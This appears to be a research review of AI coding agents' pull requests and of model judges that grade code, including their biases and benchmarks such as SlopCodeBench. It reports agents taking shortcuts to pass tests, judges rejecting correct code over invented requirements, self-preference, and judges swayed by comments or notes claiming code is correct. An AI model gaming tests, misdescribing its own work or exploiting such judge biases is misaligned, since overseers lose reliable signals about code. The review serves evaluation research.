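Hardly any of these categories concern readability or style. Maintainers may still care about both, since they often reject pull requests without giving a reason. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 59 of 92 rejected pull requests had no explanation. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also found that rejections often went unexplained. When maintainers did give reasons, they mostly cited bugs, design flaws or missing tests. Style accounted for 3.7% of rejections. Some failures come from the service behind the agent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by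 Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 23 cases in which the agent crashed, became unreachable or, in one example, hit a usage limit.

Excessive size is a problem more specific to agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared a sample of pull requests from agents and humans, and all those rejected for being too large came from agents. Reviewers usually ask for such changes to be split into several smaller ones.

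Many maintainers also object to AI contributions as such. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests, opened up to July 2026, that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-value AI output. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason. Another 141 broke the project's rules on AI, and in 117 the only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Another 64 were incorrect fixes, and 36 drew specific complaints about poor code or tests. The study cannot show how common bad AI code is, because it covers only pull requests that maintainers had already singled out, and about 42% of them come from two projects.

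*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when they still had doubts about code, they were more likely to withhold approval if AI had written it. The answers are self-reported, but they support METR's decision to hide who had written each patch.

### Does the gap persist in 2026?

No published study appears to have repeated METR's blind review with newer models. One commenter in the forum discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that METR's sample stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and so misses a jump in quality that users noticed with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

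*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no clear increase in public merge rates when developers had access to a higher-scoring model. The paper used a natural experiment. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was an estimated 1.4 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Five ordinary model upgrades did not raise the share either.

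But in a sample of 2,019 of these pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and in 90% of cases no other account had approved the change. A merge here mostly means that developers were satisfied with their own agents' work. They were merging over 90% of their pull requests even before Fable 5 was released, which left little room for improvement. Hua's result is evidence that higher benchmark scores did not change how much work people finished, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether an independent maintainer would accept the code.

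A merge doesn't guarantee that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged performance fixes written by agents and found that nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Of the 28 fixes whose accompanying tests the researchers could check, 17 had tests that also pass on the old, slow code, so those tests could not have shown the reviewer that the fix worked.

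Some evidence suggests that code quality has not automatically improved along with test scores. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The newer model solved 133 and the older one 108. On the 71 tasks that both solved, two programs that compute static metrics found no significant difference between their patches. A comparison of an older and a newer DeepSeek model gave the same result. Such programs look for known patterns of risky or complicated code, so they would miss many problems maintainers complain about, such as a new function that duplicates an existing one.

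A benchmark built on maintainers' own criteria also suggests that a gap remains. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model at the benchmark's launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8, met the standard on 13.4% of the hardest tasks.

Maintainers writing in late 2026 report that AI contributions have improved but still have familiar faults. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. De Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. He still finds that many agents take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library.

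Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, is more critical. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), he reports that he still sees plenty of AI code that is technically correct but misses the point. Some of it fixes the wrong problem, some fixes a problem nobody has, and some treats a symptom without fixing the cause. For example, several contributors sent patches that each added a special case for one kind of database query. Each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution. Another pull request started with more than 1,200 changed lines, and the project merged a version with 191 after several rounds of review. He says all three faults are also common in human pull requests, but he gives no count for either group.

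## Can a model judge tell working code from broken code?

Maintainers spend much of their time on AI-written pull requests that don't work, so a model judge that could filter these out first would be useful. Correctness is also the easiest thing to check a judge on, because researchers can run the code. Checking a verdict on readability requires human opinions, which can conflict. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

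### Choosing between two programs

Jiang and colleagues built their benchmark, CodeJudgeBench, from 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They had up to seven models attempt the problems several times and ran the accompanying tests on every attempt. An attempt counted as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. They paired one good attempt with one bad attempt, both drawn at random, and dropped problems on which a model's attempts were all good or all bad. The judge reads the problem and both attempts and must pick the better one. Ties are not allowed, so a judge that guesses scores 50%.

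The 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

- code generation (2,103 pairs): the judge compares two programs for the same problem;
- code repair (2,409 pairs): the judge also sees a broken program with its error message, and picks the repair that works;
- test generation (840 pairs): the judge compares two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose expected output is right.

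Of the 26 judges, those that reason at length before answering did much better than the rest. These are five of the results, as percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
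| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model, beat Self-Taught-70B on all three tasks, even though Self-Taught-70B is about nine times larger and Meta trained it specifically to judge. The figures date from the summer of 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best judges perform today. The kinds of mistakes the judges made are more likely to have persisted.

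A model judge's choice can depend on the order in which it sees two programs. Jiang and colleagues showed judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. In the first version of their paper, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the working program 64% of the time when it came first and 73% of the time when it came second. The difference reached 14 points for some judges and was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version published in July 2026 adds that renamed variables and misleading comments also affect every judge's choices.

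Judges did worse when they had to score each program separately from 1 to 5. When ten open models scored the code-generation pairs this way, about half of the comparisons ended in a tie. QwQ-32B gave the working program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the broken one the higher score in 7%, and both the same score in 47%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the broken program the higher score more often than the working one.

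### Harder problems and subtler bugs

Judges become less accurate as problems get harder, but the size of the drop depends on how difficulty is defined. In the August 2025 version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99% of the easy code-generation pairs right and 62% of the hard ones. This gap is partly circular, because Jiang and colleagues rated each pair's difficulty by how many of the top judges got it right. The first version sorted pairs by the difficulty of the original contest problems. With that sorting, the same judge scored 92% on easy problems and 78% on hard ones.

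A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the working program in about 90% of the code-generation pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 81% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 70% of those it had written itself. Each pair includes a failed program, and stronger models tend to fail on harder problems and in less obvious ways. As models get better at writing code, a judge may therefore have to improve just to stay as accurate.

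People who use judges to select code usually have more than two candidates. To imitate this, the researchers sampled five solutions per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a working solution to every broken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code but only 42% with its own. The best result on Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was 44%, by Claude 4 Sonnet. Because a single wrong comparison is enough to fail, a judge that does decently on pairs can still be poor at choosing among several solutions.

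*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, compares having a model predict directly whether code is correct with having it write unit tests for the code to pass. Both methods struggled on harder problems. Combining them worked consistently better than using either alone, as one would expect if they often fail on different programs. The generated tests were more accurate and more varied when the model wrote them one after another, with the earlier ones in view, than when it wrote each one independently.

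### Rejecting code that works

A code reviewer usually judges one program at a time, so it can reject working code or accept broken code. Jin and Chen (2026) measured both errors in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using more than 700 short Python tasks from three older benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models received the task description and one program at a time and, without running any code, judged whether the program met the description.

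The researchers used three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation. The third asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was "no", an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the percentage of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
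| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

On all three benchmarks, every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The models did catch some extra bugs with the longer prompts, but wrong rejections rose a lot. On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

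Jin and Chen's result seems to conflict with CodeJudgeBench, where models that reasoned more judged better. The difference may be that Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. The longer prompts could still suggest that there was something to explain and fix. Their result is a good reason to avoid that kind of prompt, but it doesn't show that reasoning before a verdict makes a judge worse.

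The researchers also sorted the 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48%, the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input that would expose it. In another 14% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where `<=` belonged, and in 12% it misread the task. The models rarely complained about style or speed, so strictness about code quality explains little of the problem. Some of the rejections may be defensible, though, because the study treats the benchmarks' solutions as correct by definition, and many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence that leaves details open.

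The models' explanations were unreliable even when their verdicts were right. When they correctly rejected a buggy program, they described the symptom, such as a wrong output, at least 91% of the time, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. One program was supposed to count the digits of a number, but its loop stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The judge correctly reported that the count would be wrong but attributed the error to missing logic instead of the incorrect stopping value. A developer who followed that explanation could easily rewrite the wrong part of the code.

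Running the code removed many false rejections. Whenever a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, a script ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and behaved the same, or if only the original passed, the script overturned the rejection. On average across the five models, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 points. But the script used the benchmark's own tests, and someone who already has good tests needs a judge much less.

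### How many of the accepted solutions work?

CodeJudgeBench and the study by Jin and Chen both use equal numbers of working and broken programs. Real batches are rarely so even, and the mix affects what a judge's approval is worth, as it does for any grader. If p is the share of solutions that are correct, a the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

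share of accepted solutions that are correct = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Take an invented judge that accepts 85% of correct solutions and 25% of wrong ones, and give it two batches of 1,000 solutions:

| | Half are correct | A tenth are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 425 | 85 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 125 | 225 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 77% | 27% |
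| Share of all verdicts that are right | 80% | 76% |

The judge's accuracy hardly changes between the two batches, but most of the code it accepts in the second is broken. For 77% of the accepted code to work, as in the first batch, the judge would have to accept under 3% of wrong solutions instead of 25%. A judge's approval is therefore least reliable on tasks that the coding model usually fails, where people most need help finding the few solutions that work.

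A judge can even be useless when its accuracy looks slightly better than chance. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B the full records of 43,445 runs by a coding agent and asked whether each run had solved its task. They treated the test results as the correct answers. The model was right 57% of the time, but it accepted 85% of the successful runs and 85% of the failed ones, so its approval carried no information about whether a run had succeeded. About two thirds of the runs had succeeded, so accepting every run would have been right 66% of the time.

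After training on test results, the model still accepted 85% of the successful runs but only 36% of the failed ones, and its accuracy rose to 78%. But if only a tenth of the runs had succeeded, the formula implies that about 21% of the runs the model accepted would be successes.

### Judges that explore the project or run the code

A contest program is usually self-contained, but a patch to a large project depends on code in other files, and a judge that doesn't read those files has to guess what the code does. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a bug affected how years before 1000 were shortened to two digits. One patch calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. The patch crashes because Django's file defines its own `format`, which expects a date. A judge treated `format` as Python's built-in function and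 wrongly concluded that the patch gives "76" for the year 476.

The judge found the crash when a stricter prompt made it trace the code. The prompt is a form that requires the judge to write down what each patch changes, follow every test through the code, and, if it concludes that the patches differ, name a test whose results differ between them. The judge can search the whole repository but can't run the project's code.

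Ugare and Chandra tested model judges on 200 patches by an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, half of which had passed the hidden tests. The judge had to say whether each patch would get the same test results as the reference patch. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time in a single call. Letting it explore the repository raised this only to 87%, but adding the form, which made it check its assumptions, raised it to 93%. On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the form raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, but the judge needed nearly three times as many steps.

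Conditions were favourable for the judge on the 200 patches because it could read both the reference patch and the hidden tests, which nobody has for new work. Even a simple program that measured how closely a patch's text resembled the reference got 73% right, with its cut-off tuned on the same patches. The judge was also predicting test results, so where a test is too strict or too weak, a correct prediction is still a wrong verdict on the code. Its remaining mistakes came from incomplete tracing, guesses about outside libraries whose source it couldn't read, and real differences that it found but judged harmless.

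Trained judges have begun to explore repositories too. According to *Dockerless* (2026), earlier models trained to score patches worked from a fixed prompt and could not look anything up. The paper's judge searches the repository with tools before giving a verdict and does not need a working installation of the project.

An agent that can install and run the software can check some of its guesses. *The Verification Stack* (OpenHands, 2026) describes one built by the developers of the OpenHands coding agent. It reads the pull request, works out which commands or pages the change affects, and builds the project. Then it uses the changed feature as a person would, for instance by starting a server and opening the site in a browser. It posts its verdict with the commands, outputs and screenshots as evidence. If several different approaches fail, it reports what it could not verify, which a judge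 limited to "yes" and "no" cannot do.

OpenAI's reviewer can run code too, but it gained that ability at the same time as access to the repository, so its better results don't show how much running the code contributed. Trębacz explains that OpenAI deliberately lets the deployed reviewer miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and after 53% of its comments on those written by people. These rates are only a rough measure of accuracy, since authors can ignore a valid comment or act on a trivial one.

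A judge that runs code can still overcorrect if it also decides what the code should do. In the study by Lu and colleagues, agents judged patches by running tests they had written themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected about half of the correct patches. By the formula, if only a tenth of the patches were correct, roughly 33% of those that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct, compared with roughly 25% of those that passed Claude Opus 4.8's more lenient tests.

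The 82% for the best judge of 2025 and the 93% for Claude Opus 4.5 can't be compared directly, because the first judge was given two contest programs and no tests, while the second was given a reference solution and the tests. Opus 4.5, the newest model that any of these studies scored as a judge, is about a year old. The frontier models of late 2026 may well judge better, but these studies don't measure how well they judge new code without a reference patch or hidden tests.

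## What sways a model judge's view of code quality?

Running a program can test a judge's verdict on whether it is correct, but not on whether it is well written. Researchers can check verdicts on quality in three other ways. They can compare the judge's verdicts with those of experienced developers, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two candidates, and see whether the verdict changes. They can also see whether the code the judge rated lower causes more problems later, which takes longest because somebody first has to build on the code. A judge whose verdicts change with the order is unreliable, but stable verdicts can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the shorter program would give the same verdict in either order, even when the longer program was better written.

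### Do judges agree with developers?

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested how well 13 model judges could predict choices that developers had made while working. In code completion, the developer picked one of two suggestions to insert into a file. In instructed editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two edits. In chat, the developer asked a question and picked the better of two replies. Each setting had at least 500 pairs.

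The researchers gave each judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and dropped the pairs on which its answer changed. The table shows the judge that did best on its remaining pairs in each setting.

| Setting | Best judge | Matches the developer, changed answers dropped | Matches the developer in both orders | Other people match the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 56% | 83% |
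| Instructed edits | Skywork Critic 70B | 56% | 32% | 67% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 67% | 24% | 70% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the third column and 25% in the fourth. The last column shows how often a majority of annotators chose the same answer as the original developer. It is the fairest ceiling for a judge, but it is based on only 30 pairs per setting, so each figure could easily be off by 15 points. In code completion, people probably predict developers' choices better than the judges do. In the other two settings, the sample is too small to tell.

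Swapping the order is the standard remedy for order effects. Out of 100 completion pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the developer on about 56, disagreed on 26, and changed its answer or gave no usable one on the other 18. Swapping exposes those 18, which can then go to a person or count as ties, but it doesn't fix the 26 stable disagreements. It can also leave few usable judgments. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically to judge, gave a consistent answer on only about a third of the chat pairs. Two reward models give numerical scores that don't depend on the order, but they agreed with developers on just 46% to 61% of pairs.

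To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria, such as error handling and clarity, and had a model mark which answer in each pair met each criterion better. They then estimated how strongly each criterion predicted the developers' choices and the judges' choices. The strength differed significantly between the two groups for eight criteria. In completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was functional and logical, and less to its clarity. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones.

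The researchers suggest that clarity may depend on team conventions, which developers know but the judge can't see. They didn't test the obvious remedy of giving the judge examples of the project's own code. OpenAI's reviewer did better with access to the whole repository, but its gains mostly concerned faults in the code.

A developer may accept a suggestion because it is useful at that moment, even if it is not the easiest to maintain. Ratings of specific properties measure code quality more directly, but more of them exist for descriptions of code than for code itself. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people rated short summaries of code. The study measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

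| Property of the summary | Agreement between people, Java | Agreement between people, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the content | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Concise | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fluent and understandable | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Even with written guidelines, people agreed less about whether a summary was concise or readable than about whether it covered the content. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes the agreement between model judges and people on code and summaries as moderate to substantial. Those terms usually mean values between about 0.4 and 0.8, and most of the figures for agreement between people are in that range too. The paper also reports that even the best models often misjudge quality.

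Agreement also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.81 between judges' scores and human scores for code translated between programming languages. The best traditional metric, which compares the text with a reference, reached 0.34. But a good translation mainly has to do what the original did, so this result may not carry over to readability.

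There appear to be no direct comparisons between model scores and blind expert ratings of maintainability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) criticizes how few studies of AI-written code collect developers' opinions, and mentions one in which a single master's student rated every solution for clarity, readability and structure. It also discusses a study that concluded model judges could potentially replace people in some software tasks, but argues that the study doesn't prove this would be safe.

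### Comments, names and unused code

Researchers can learn more from stability tests, because these tests don't require experts to agree on the right answer. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, each with one working and one broken human-written program. They removed all comments and then made one of six edits that don't change what the program does. Six models judged whether each program was correct.

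The table shows the results for two of the judges on Python programs. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of programs the judge called correct. Before the edits, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the working programs and 37% of the broken ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 64% and 19%.

| Edit | GPT-4o, working | GPT-4o, broken | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broken |
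|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment that the code is correct | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Comment implying an expert wrote it | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| One unused function | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

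Labelling a program "correct code" made both judges accept more programs, whether or not they worked. The effect was largest for the open Llama models. Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate rose by 34 percentage points for working Python programs and 25 for broken ones. Larger models weren't reliably less susceptible. Misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's verdicts more than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

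Moon and colleagues asked judges about correctness, so their results don't directly measure bias in quality scores. But some of their edits make code harder to work with. Developers have to work out what a name like `zhVMfD` stands for, and they have to read an unused function before they can ignore it. A good judge of quality would mark both down. In this experiment, random names usually made judges more favourable, and so did adding enough unused functions. When the researchers added eight unused functions to Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the broken ones, up from 37%.

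As a remedy, the researchers tried prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging. The average shift caused by the edits fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on broken programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on working ones, but the judge's accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from about 72% to 67%. Stripping out the comments would remove four of the six cues. That makes sense when judging correctness, but less so when judging quality, since useful comments help make code readable.

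### A preference for some coding styles

Later evidence from Faros AI's *The effort halo* suggests that a judge with a detailed rubric can resist comments and still be swayed by something less obvious. The company sells evaluations of coding models, so it has an interest in showing that judges need careful calibration. Its judge marks each patch against a rubric of requirements for that task, without running the code or seeing which model wrote it.

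Faros AI added comments to failed patches, including confident claims that the patch was complete, and checked that the executable code stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score moved by less than 0.01. Adding a combination of logging, error handling and comments to 149 failed Python patches lowered the average by 0.05, mainly because the judge marked them down for going beyond the task. This design is sound because it compares each patch with its original version. The results differ from those of Moon and colleagues, perhaps because of the rubric or the newer judges.

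The company's evidence for a style bias is weaker. It compared the average scores of failed patches from different sources, and found that differences remained when it kept only the patches that had passed none of their tests. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with one harness, Agentless, and 0.47 with another, SWE-agent. The company attributes the gap to coding style, since the model was the same. But a harness also affects how close a patch comes to working, and different harnesses fail on different tasks. Some of the patches may also have been right, because SWE-bench tests reject some correct solutions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to style.

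A judge's errors can be handled without knowing their cause. Faros AI treats score differences below 0.07 as ties, which in its data corresponds to about ten percentage points of actual success rate. For closer comparisons, it runs real tests on a small sample of tasks, estimates how much the judge overrates or underrates each model, and corrects the scores. It reports that this recovered most of the lost ranking accuracy on held-out data. The method works for a judge of correctness, but a judge of maintainability would need a sample of trusted ratings in place of the tests.

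### Claims in the prompt

The prompt's description of the code can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues tested twelve possible biases using CodeJudgeBench's pairs of working and broken answers. One was the order of the two answers. For the others, they added short notes about the answers to the prompt and left the code unchanged. One note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft.

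The three judges were a GPT model from OpenAI and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The table gives the percentage of code-generation pairs that two of them judged correctly under some of the notes.

| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first program works | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, second program works | GPT, first program works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
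| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 88.9 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 89.2 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 84.2 |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 58.3 | 47.2 | 73.8 |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4 | 72.1 | 70.0 |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program more than 90% of the time, whether or not it worked. The note about a detailed response pushed the judge towards the second program. The judge only read a claim that the answer was long, so this result need not conflict with the finding that judges prefer long explanations in chat.

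To save money, the researchers tested GPT with these notes only when the first program was the working one. Its higher scores under some notes aren't evidence of better judgment, since a judge that simply favoured the first program would also score higher. The drops are easier to interpret. On test generation, a note that the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia cut GPT's accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

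The study also shows why stability alone is a poor measure of a judge. Given the same code-generation prompt twice, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict 59% of the time. Adding the note about tone raised this to 86%, because the model was following the note. Without any note, GPT repeated its verdict on 85% of the code-generation pairs and 93% of the repair pairs, but only 70% of the test-generation pairs.

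Two of the three judges are far smaller than the models companies normally use for grading, so the most dramatic figures are probably not typical. Qwen3-4B also gave a usable verdict only 44% of the time, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest. Still, such notes can easily end up in a real prompt, because an agent that submits a patch usually describes it and may well call its own work refined or robust. The simplest remedy is to leave that description out of the judge's prompt.

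Zhao and colleagues also recommend showing each pair in both orders, repeating the judgment, and referring the case to tests or a person if the verdict changes. Their results show that these checks can detect unstable verdicts, but they did not measure how much following this advice improves the final decisions.

### Do models prefer their own work?

A model that grades its own code may be too generous. This bias is hard to measure, because a good model's answers may deserve high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

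Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference with another method that needs less human work. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, and had two other models score them from 0 to 10. They then paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 and measured how often each judge picked its own answer. They subtracted a baseline based on other models' answers to allow for order effects and general tastes in style. Stronger models were not fairer, and several that could easily tell good answers from bad ones still clearly favoured their own.

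The result depends on the two scoring models correctly identifying which answers are equally good. On deliberately close cases, their labels of "equal" or "unequal" matched three human experts' judgments 80% of the time. The researchers reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on separate dimensions before reaching a verdict.

Judges may prefer a familiar style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story requirements, all chosen from a shared list. When the judges didn't know who had chosen each set, they no longer favored their own. Labeling a set as the judge's own choice raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false.

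Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution, though it may matter less for code. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT that its own model family had written the first program, its accuracy changed by less than one point on code generation and repair and fell by three points on test generation. Hiding the name does not hide the code's style, so using a judge from a different model family than the author's is a useful second precaution.

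### Narrow questions and several judges

Model judges seem to agree with people more when the question is narrow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators answered yes-or-no questions about the conduct of coding agents in 200 cases, and the researchers compared the majority answers with the answers of three model judges. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on specific checks, such as whether the agent had left its working environment intact. They agreed less on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track the agent's actions through a long log and decide whether the overall result met the task's requirements.

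Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict isn't enough by itself to make its judgment reliable. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* describes a study in which Llama 2 gave yes-or-no verdicts on the quality of written software requirements. Its agreement with experts was moderate for simple requirements and poor for complex ones. For code, this suggests asking narrow questions, such as whether a patch duplicates an existing function, rather than whether it is maintainable. However, neither study tested such questions on code quality, and a list of narrow questions can miss problems nobody thought to include.

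Using several judges helps with errors that differ from one judge to the next. Yang and colleagues averaged two models' scores for this reason, and the two scores were within one point of each other for 91% of the answers. Agreement between models can also help show where a judge is usable. According to research cited in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, a model can replace one human rater on some software tasks, and those tend to be tasks on which different models agree.

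But models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and the mistakes are harder to spot because the judges agree. The judges in these studies often share biases. A comment claiming that the code was correct swayed all six judges that Moon and colleagues tested, and most of the notes about tone, refinement and length pushed both Qwen models in the same direction.

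## What happens to code when agents keep extending their own work?

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs several times in *SlopCodeBench* and measured the code after every round. In SWE-bench, by contrast, nobody builds on the patches that agents write, so the benchmark can't show whether those patches make later changes easier or harder.

### One program, several checkpoints

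SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch to meet a specification. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its existing program. Every checkpoint is a fresh session, and only the working directory carries over, so the agent has to work out its earlier design from the code alone.

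The specifications describe only outward behavior, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the files, functions and classes, and it never sees the tests or their results. Orlanski and colleagues argue that starting a benchmark from a human project, or naming the functions to write, reveals part of the design. They wrote the problems by hand and dropped those that frontier agents could solve in one go. The tests run each program from the outside, so agents could use any language, but the published results cover only Python.

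One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text;
2. search JavaScript and C++ files too;
3. match code by its structure, so that `$X == $X` finds any comparison of something with itself;
4. select particular kinds of code element and fix matches automatically;
5. support Go, Rust and Java.

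If the agent ties its search logic to Python at the first checkpoint, it has to rework that logic at the second and again at the fifth. Putting everything specific to a language behind a common interface lets it add new languages without changing the rest of the code. The third checkpoint also tests the design, because regular expressions are poor at matching structure. The program now has to parse each file, and its output needs a new field for whatever `$X` matched.

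Orlanski's blog post *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* compares how three models handled the third checkpoint. Each model's program already had a function that looked for matches to the search rules. GPT-5.2-Codex added a second loop to this function, which grew to over 140 lines and built the same kind of result in four places. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the function skip the new rules and handled them elsewhere, with near-copies of existing code. Anyone who later changes the output format has to find and update every copy. Claude Opus 4.5 did better by adding one branch to the function and putting the new logic in its own class, though its program parses every pattern again for every file.

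Opus 4.5 wrote less tidy code for another problem, a circuit simulator. At the fourth checkpoint, the program had to read numbers with unknown digits. The agent copied its 65-line function for reading numbers, adapted the copy, and kept both versions through the remaining four checkpoints. Orlanski estimates that one function with an extra option would have saved more than 60 lines.

### Strict, isolated and core solve rates

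Each checkpoint has tests for behavior that the specification mentions or shows (the core tests), for error handling, and for less obvious cases. From the second checkpoint on, the tests from all earlier checkpoints also run again. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

- strict: the program passes every test, old and new;
- isolated: it passes every new test, whatever happens on the old ones;
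- core: it passes the core tests for the current checkpoint.

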